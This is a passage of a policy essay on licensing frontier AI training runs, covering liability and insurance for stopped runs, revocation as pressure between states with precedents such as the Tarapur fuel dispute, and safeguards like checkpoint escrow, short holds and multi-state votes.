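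An operator has to act within an hour, long before anyone knows whether the order was lawful. If it obeys an order that a court later overturns, the developer may sue it for breach of contract. If it waits, it may face the FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $10 million a day. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that most agreements with AI providers broadly permit suspension for regulatory compliance, but CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI shows that a powerful customer can negotiate narrower terms.

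Two US laws already protect companies that comply with government orders. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, courts cannot hold a person liable for acts done in good faith in reliance on the Act. The Defense Production Act protects those who comply with an order under it even if a court later declares the order invalid. Neither would automatically cover an order from a new licensing body, so a licensing law would need its own liability protection.

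That protection should have limits, because an operator that could never be sued would have little reason to check whether an order was genuine. It should apply only if the operator received a written order, confirmed it with the issuer, stopped only the run that the order covered and preserved the checkpoint. An operator that cut off a customer after an informal call, or stopped the wrong job through gross negligence, should remain liable. Operators also should not collect full fees from the developer while renting the same chips to a new customer.

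### Insurance and a common fund

Ordinary business interruption insurance would rarely help, because it normally requires physical damage. Political risk insurance comes closer to covering the loss. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, part of the World Bank Group, insures foreign investors against expropriation, but does not count genuine, non-discriminatory regulation as expropriation. A developer might therefore obtain cover for a licence withdrawn for political reasons, but not for a safety stop that turned out to be unnecessary.

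The average cost of such stops per run could be modest. If one run in 50 were mistakenly held for 30 days at a cost of $180 million, the expected loss would be $3.6 million per run, or 0.6 per cent of the example run's price. But there are so few frontier runs that this risk is hard to pool. If 20 developers each paid 1 per cent of the price of a $600 million run into a common fund, it would collect $120 million, too little to cover one such hold.

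Developers could cover the cost of mistaken stops without locking up money in advance by copying US nuclear insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must contribute to a shared pool after an accident at any plant if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. Ten developers that each promised to pay up to $30 million after a mistaken stop could cover $300 million, enough for a 45-day hold. To discourage carelessness, the fund should refuse claims from developers that hid test results or missed deadlines, and pay only part of any other claim.

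The table applies these rules to the example run. In every row, the operator must try to re-let the chips but otherwise bears no loss if it obeyed in good faith. This is also a proposal, since some current contracts would leave the operator without fees.

| Cause of lapse | $360 million already spent | $240 million in reserved chips, less re-letting | Delay | Settled law or argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
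| Expiry with a renewal pending | No loss, since the run continues or the checkpoint survives | Issuer, if it stops the run despite a timely application | Developer | Timely renewal is settled for many US federal licences; applying it to training and making the issuer pay are arguments |
| Expiry with no application | Developer, if it loses the checkpoint | Developer | Developer | Largely settled by contract where the operator can still supply the chips |
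| Suspension over paperwork | No loss, since the checkpoint survives | Developer, then the issuer once it misses its own deadline | Developer | The developer's duty to pay is largely settled, subject to its contract; the issuer's share is an argument |
| Suspension or revocation for danger | Developer, if the issuer finally orders deletion | Developer, with help from a common fund if it reported honestly and the alarm was false | Developer | US courts have refused compensation for lost permits; payment for a deleted model is undecided; the fund is an argument |
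| Political withdrawal | The state responsible, if the checkpoint is lost | The state responsible | The state responsible, for profits the developer can prove | Tribunals have compensated some foreign investors under treaties; US courts have refused permit holders; a general duty to pay is an argument |

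## Revocation as a means of pressure between states

Compensation for a politically motivated revocation would come years after the run stopped, if at all, so a government could still gain by threatening to revoke a licence. The threat is strongest when a run is nearly complete, because the developer has paid for almost all of it but does not yet have the finished model. Economists call this hold-up, where one side makes an investment it cannot recover elsewhere and the other then demands better terms.

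### How the threat grows during a run

Suppose the example run of 100,000 chips has reached day 90 of 100, and the developer has spent $540 million. The host state orders the operator to stop, then offers to let the run continue if the developer's home government drops a tariff. If the developer can move the checkpoint, it can finish on other chips for about $60 million; otherwise it has to start again, which would cost $600 million and take another 100 days.

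| Day of the stop | Finishing elsewhere from the checkpoint | Starting again | Extra cost of losing the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $540 million | $600 million | $60 million |
| 50 | $300 million | $600 million | $300 million |
| 90 | $60 million | $600 million | $540 million |

The extra cost rises by $6 million a day, so a government planning to use the threat would do best to wait. The table does not include the delay, which may matter more to the developer's home state than the cost. A developer that could find only 10,000 free chips on day 90 would need another 100 days to finish, even with the checkpoint.

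Moving the checkpoint helps against pressure from a host state but much less against pressure from the licence issuer, because after a revocation no operator anywhere that honours the licensing system could take the job. Moving it would also let a developer with a dangerous model escape a justified stop. The rules therefore have to distinguish justified stops from those used as pressure, without relying on the word of the government that ordered the stop.

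A government need not threaten revocation openly, because a slow renewal or an unexplained inspection could have the same effect. A state that earns money from hosting data centres would be reluctant to apply such pressure, since the damage to its reputation would drive customers away. That damage would deter a state much less if it mainly wanted to delay a rival.

### How fear of a cut-off weakens the licence

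A government that expects other states to use revocation as pressure has a reason to keep its developers' training runs at home. The state that wants the model to succeed would then also control the cloud operator that is supposed to stop the run. An international licence issuer would lose a foreign operator that could keep independent records and switch off the chips.

Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The possibility that the United States would deny others its GPS signal was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Lawfare, citing an index by the think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 more than 50 countries had launched nearly 130 initiatives to build AI capabilities free of foreign control.

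Few of these countries could pay for a frontier run. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who wrote the paper behind the Surrey announcement, consider it almost impossible for Britain to compete directly with the United States and China. Fear of a cut-off would therefore lead the richest states to withdraw from foreign data centres, while smaller states would remain dependent. Yet the richest states' runs are the ones a licence most needs to cover.

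### Uranium for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the Tarapur nuclear power station near Bombay with enriched uranium for 30 years. India promised to use only American enriched uranium there, so it had no second supplier. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States began to apply pressure and sanctions, according to ThePrint.

India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the lower house of parliament that changes in American procedures had delayed fuel deliveries from 1975 onward (Lok Sabha, *Reported decision of US Govt. to terminate nuclear fuel supply Agreement*, 1981). He said a 1978 US law then required buyers to open all their nuclear sites to international inspection, a condition that was not in the 1963 agreement. India replied that a later domestic law could not change an existing agreement.

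The United States withheld fuel that India had requested in 1978 and 1979 while negotiating for wider inspections, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then declined to license the shipments, and President Carter overruled it. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), Carter told Congress that a refusal might let India claim that the United States had broken their agreement. India could then have considered itself free to reprocess the fuel it already had, which yields plutonium. Carter also wanted closer ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so foreign policy influenced the approval as well as the earlier delay.

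One of the two shipments arrived, but by April 1981 the other had not, and Washington had still not acted on an application from the previous September. Samar Mukherjee, a member of India's parliament, accused the United States of using delay to blackmail India into accepting new conditions. American negotiators suggested ending the agreement by mutual consent.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France replace it as Tarapur's fuel supplier on the same terms. France accepted that India could reprocess the fuel but then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, as Rao explained in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house (*Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). French fuel arrived in May 1983. As the arrangement was ending, France indicated that it might extend it if India signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to India Environment Portal's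 *France stops supply of uranium*. India planned to use its own fuel instead, and Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) reports that the United States finally conceded India's right to reprocess.

The United States had reason to be concerned, since India had tested a nuclear device and refused to rule out another test. But twenty years of pressure did not make India sign the treaty, and gave it a strong reason to stop depending on foreign fuel. A second supplier also helped less than it might have, because Washington had chosen a country that made a similar demand.

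### Chip plants, a refinery and a prosecutor's email

The United States gave much more notice in 2025, when it withdrew standing permissions for foreign chip plants in China. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had been able to bring most American equipment into their Chinese plants without individual licences. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) gave them 120 days to obtain licences. The bureau said it intended to grant licences for operating existing plants but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology.

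The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), also covered a former Intel plant in Dalian. It attributes the removals to a committee decision and gives no further reason. The bureau issued the rule without public comment and expected it to lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. Before the deadline, the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in The Standard's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

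The plants could keep operating, but a yearly approval replaced their open-ended permission, and each renewal gives Washington another chance to make demands. In the example run, 120 days' notice would remove the threat, because the developer could finish training from any point in the run. But 120 days would be far too long if the model were dangerous.

The European Union put Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, under sanctions on 18 July 2025. Microsoft ended its services to Nayara without notice on 28 July, and Nayara complained that it could no longer reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. The company sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored everything on 30 July, just before the hearing, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025).

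The court closed the case without deciding whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law had required the suspension. If so, Microsoft did more than the law demanded because it feared European penalties. Restoring the services could not undo the sanctions' other effects. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara was already cutting back refinery operations because it lacked fuel storage and ship owners wanted to end their contracts.

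The facts are less clear in the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. According to JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that the company said it had stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account. Both claims could be true, since closing one person's account would not end service to the court. But who decided to disconnect him is still disputed. An operator that stops a training run should keep the written order and record who gave it, or the developer's government may never learn whom to hold responsible.

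### Reactions to the June 2026 order

When the US government restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026, users in allied countries lost access without warning. The government had not consulted its intelligence partners or NATO countries beforehand, according to Social Cyber, a researcher's website. An opinion piece in Mint, an Indian newspaper, objected that the US government had disrupted the work of Indian institutions, which did not answer to it.

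In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies had become a critical weakness. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said that Britain should develop "technologies that no one else can do without", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Britain could then withhold those technologies if another state cut it off. That threat might deter a cut-off, but it would also make it easier for a dispute over one training run to spread to other industries.

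The European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act earlier that month to reduce "critical external dependencies". The proposal would support AI research, expand data-centre capacity and steer public purchasing towards European cloud providers. The law firm Bristows expected Brussels to see the order as a vindication of its policy, but doubted whether legislation and subsidies could create a thriving European industry so late (Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026)). More European data centres would protect European developers from an American host state, but not from an international issuer or from American control over the supply of chips.

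Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would address the main weakness of contracts, which is that a company must obey its own government whatever it has promised a customer. They also recommend running frontier models on local machines as protection against a "foreign kill switch". Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its recommendations concern access to finished models. A guarantee for training would also have to cover the chips and the checkpoint.

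Not everyone concluded that countries should build their own models. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues against this, although it describes governments and businesses scrambling for workarounds. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Computer Weekly that states should aim for "managed interdependence", partly by using suppliers in several countries.

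### Safeguards against a political revocation

The easiest safeguard is to require the issuer to give written reasons that name the checkpoint, the test result and the change that would remove the danger. A dishonest government could still invent a danger, but independent testers could then repeat the test on the same checkpoint. The June order and the rule on chip plants gave the companies no such details to check. If the evidence is secret, a few security-cleared reviewers from different countries could examine it.

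A revocation could also require the agreement of several states. If three of five governments must vote to end a run, no government can end it alone. But if each renewal needed all five signatures, any one government could block it. Friendly governments may still make the same demand, as they did at Tarapur, so the states should come from more than one alliance. Whatever the voting rule, the host state could still cut off the electricity.

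A short time limit on holds would make delay less useful as a means of pressure. A seven-day hold on the example run would cost $42 million in idle chips, compared with $270 million for the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. The issuer should also have to show new facts before ordering another hold, because otherwise it could renew the hold every week.

Time limits work only if somebody can enforce them quickly. Nayara recovered its services within two days of going to court, but it could sue in its own country. A developer might face courts in the host state that are slow or obedient to the government, and an issuer that is immune from suit. A licensing treaty could set up a standing panel of judges and technical experts that must rule on a hold within seven days and can end it.

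If the issuer's notice cites no danger, the developer should be able to continue training until its appeal is decided. On day 90 of a 100-day run, this would probably let it finish. That is acceptable if the dispute concerns a late form or a tariff, and the issuer could still restrict release of the model. But a government that wanted to stop the run would allege danger. Testing the allegation within days, and making the state pay if it had no basis, would discourage this.

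Neutral escrow, with the key split so that any two of three parties can open the file, keeps a host state from reading the checkpoint, but the state can still exert pressure by withholding the file. The developer should therefore regularly send an encrypted copy to a custodian in another country. If the panel found no danger, the custodian could release the copy to another approved data centre. The extra copy gives thieves another target. Export controls might also forbid sending it, so the licence would have to authorise the transfer in advance.

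The host state could also promise to follow the treaty's procedure before seizing or copying the checkpoint, blocking its export or cutting off the power. The IAEA approved a comparable British-led scheme for nuclear fuel, based on a promise not to interrupt commercial contracts for uranium enrichment. A government could still break such a promise, but it would be publicly breaking a treaty and could no longer present the stop as an ordinary regulatory decision.

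### The nuclear fuel bank and a reserve of chips

The last safeguard is a reserve for customers who lose their supply. The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's bank of low-enriched uranium, which fuels most power reactors. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, called for the bank in 2009, and the agency's board approved it in late 2010, according to The Diplomat (2019). Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons, so a guaranteed supply gives countries less reason to build their own plants.

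The agency owns 90 tonnes of uranium in the form of a chemical compound, stored at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. This is enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three partial reloads, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. The agency's director general decides on requests and keeps the board informed. The IAEA lists five conditions:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a power plant;
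- the country cannot buy it commercially, from another state or by other means;
- the agency's latest report found that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material;
- the board is not considering any problem with the country's inspections;
- the country has a comprehensive inspection agreement that will cover the fuel.

The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel, and it may not enrich it further, reprocess it or send it abroad without the agency's consent.

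The bank took nine years to set up after the board's decision. The agency had to negotiate a legal framework with Kazakhstan and the plant, and transit agreements with China and Russia (AKIpress, 2019). The transit agreements matter because Kazakhstan has no direct access to the open ocean, so its neighbours could otherwise have blocked a delivery. A checkpoint is easier to transport, but the developer would still need permission to export it.

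So far as public reports show, nobody has used the bank. The plant had received no requests since December 2019, according to *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* in The Astana Times. In May 2026 the stock was still 90 tonnes, according to *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The lack of requests may mean that the commercial market works well, or that the reserve discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off. It does not show how quickly the agency could deliver in a crisis.

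India would not have qualified for a fuel reserve during the Tarapur dispute, because it refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspection. A reserve for training runs could fail in the same way if its conditions covered the developer's home state in general. The conditions should concern the run itself: the licence was valid before the cut-off, the reviewers found no danger, and the developer cannot rent enough chips elsewhere.

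Uranium can be stored for years, but chips lose value while they stand idle. Keeping 100,000 chips free all year would cost about $2.2 billion at the example's prices. By comparison, donors gave $150 million to run the fuel bank for 20 years, according to Al Bayan. It would be more practical for operators in several countries to pledge to clear chips for a stranded run. Finishing from day 90 would require 100,000 chips for ten days, and the developer would pay the $60 million plus the cost of displacing other customers. The pledge would help little if the developer could not move its checkpoint.

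### Acting quickly without deciding everything at once

The main objection to these safeguards is that they would slow the response to a real danger. If five governments had to read the evidence and vote before anyone could act, a dangerous model could continue to improve while they argued. *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026), from the newsletter Digital Watch, describes the same problem for released models. A low standard of evidence makes access unpredictable, and a high one may leave a dangerous system available for too long.

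The answer is to separate the decision to stop from the decision to revoke. One authorised official could order an immediate hold on a short written statement of the danger. The operator would confirm the order and complete a clean stop within about an hour. The votes, hearings and full reasons would come afterwards, while the checkpoint was in custody:

- Day 0: the operator stops the run, and the custodian secures the encrypted checkpoint.
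- Days 1 to 7: independent testers repeat the disputed test, and the panel hears the issuer and the developer.
- Day 7: the panel ends the hold or extends it once, by up to 14 days, if the danger is confirmed or the tests need more time.
- By day 21: the states vote on revocation, or the hold ends and the developer can resume.

Under this procedure, one state acting alone could impose about $42 million in idle-chip costs on the example run. Without it, the state could threaten the loss of $540 million in computing on day 90. A government could still do some damage with a short hold by timing it well, for instance in the week before a rival planned to release its model. But it could use the power only once, and would have to produce evidence within a week.

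The hardest case is a danger that testers cannot reproduce in 21 days. Ending the hold would restart a run that officials still feared, but extending it indefinitely would again let states use it to put pressure on each other. An extension beyond 21 days should therefore require a vote by the group of states that can revoke the licence. Those states could also let training resume in a sealed environment with frequent tests.

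### What trade law permits

Existing trade law would offer a developer's government little protection. The World Trade Organization's main agreements on goods, such as chips, and services, such as cloud computing, each let a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations.

The United States has long argued that only the government using the WTO's security exception can judge whether it applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure could plausibly protect security. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine met that test. In 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium that Washington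 had defended on security grounds. The United States appealed, and the rulings did not take effect because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since late 2019.

A favourable ruling would also come too late for a training run. WTO cases commonly last more than a year, only governments can bring them, and the losing state usually has to change the measure but not pay for past losses. Host states would almost certainly insist on a security exception in a licensing treaty as well. The treaty could limit that exception so that a government could stop a run it considered dangerous but would have to let the encrypted checkpoint go to the neutral custodian. Governments could then no longer withhold the checkpoint to win concessions, and those with a sincere safety concern would lose little, since nobody could use the file without the agreed consents.
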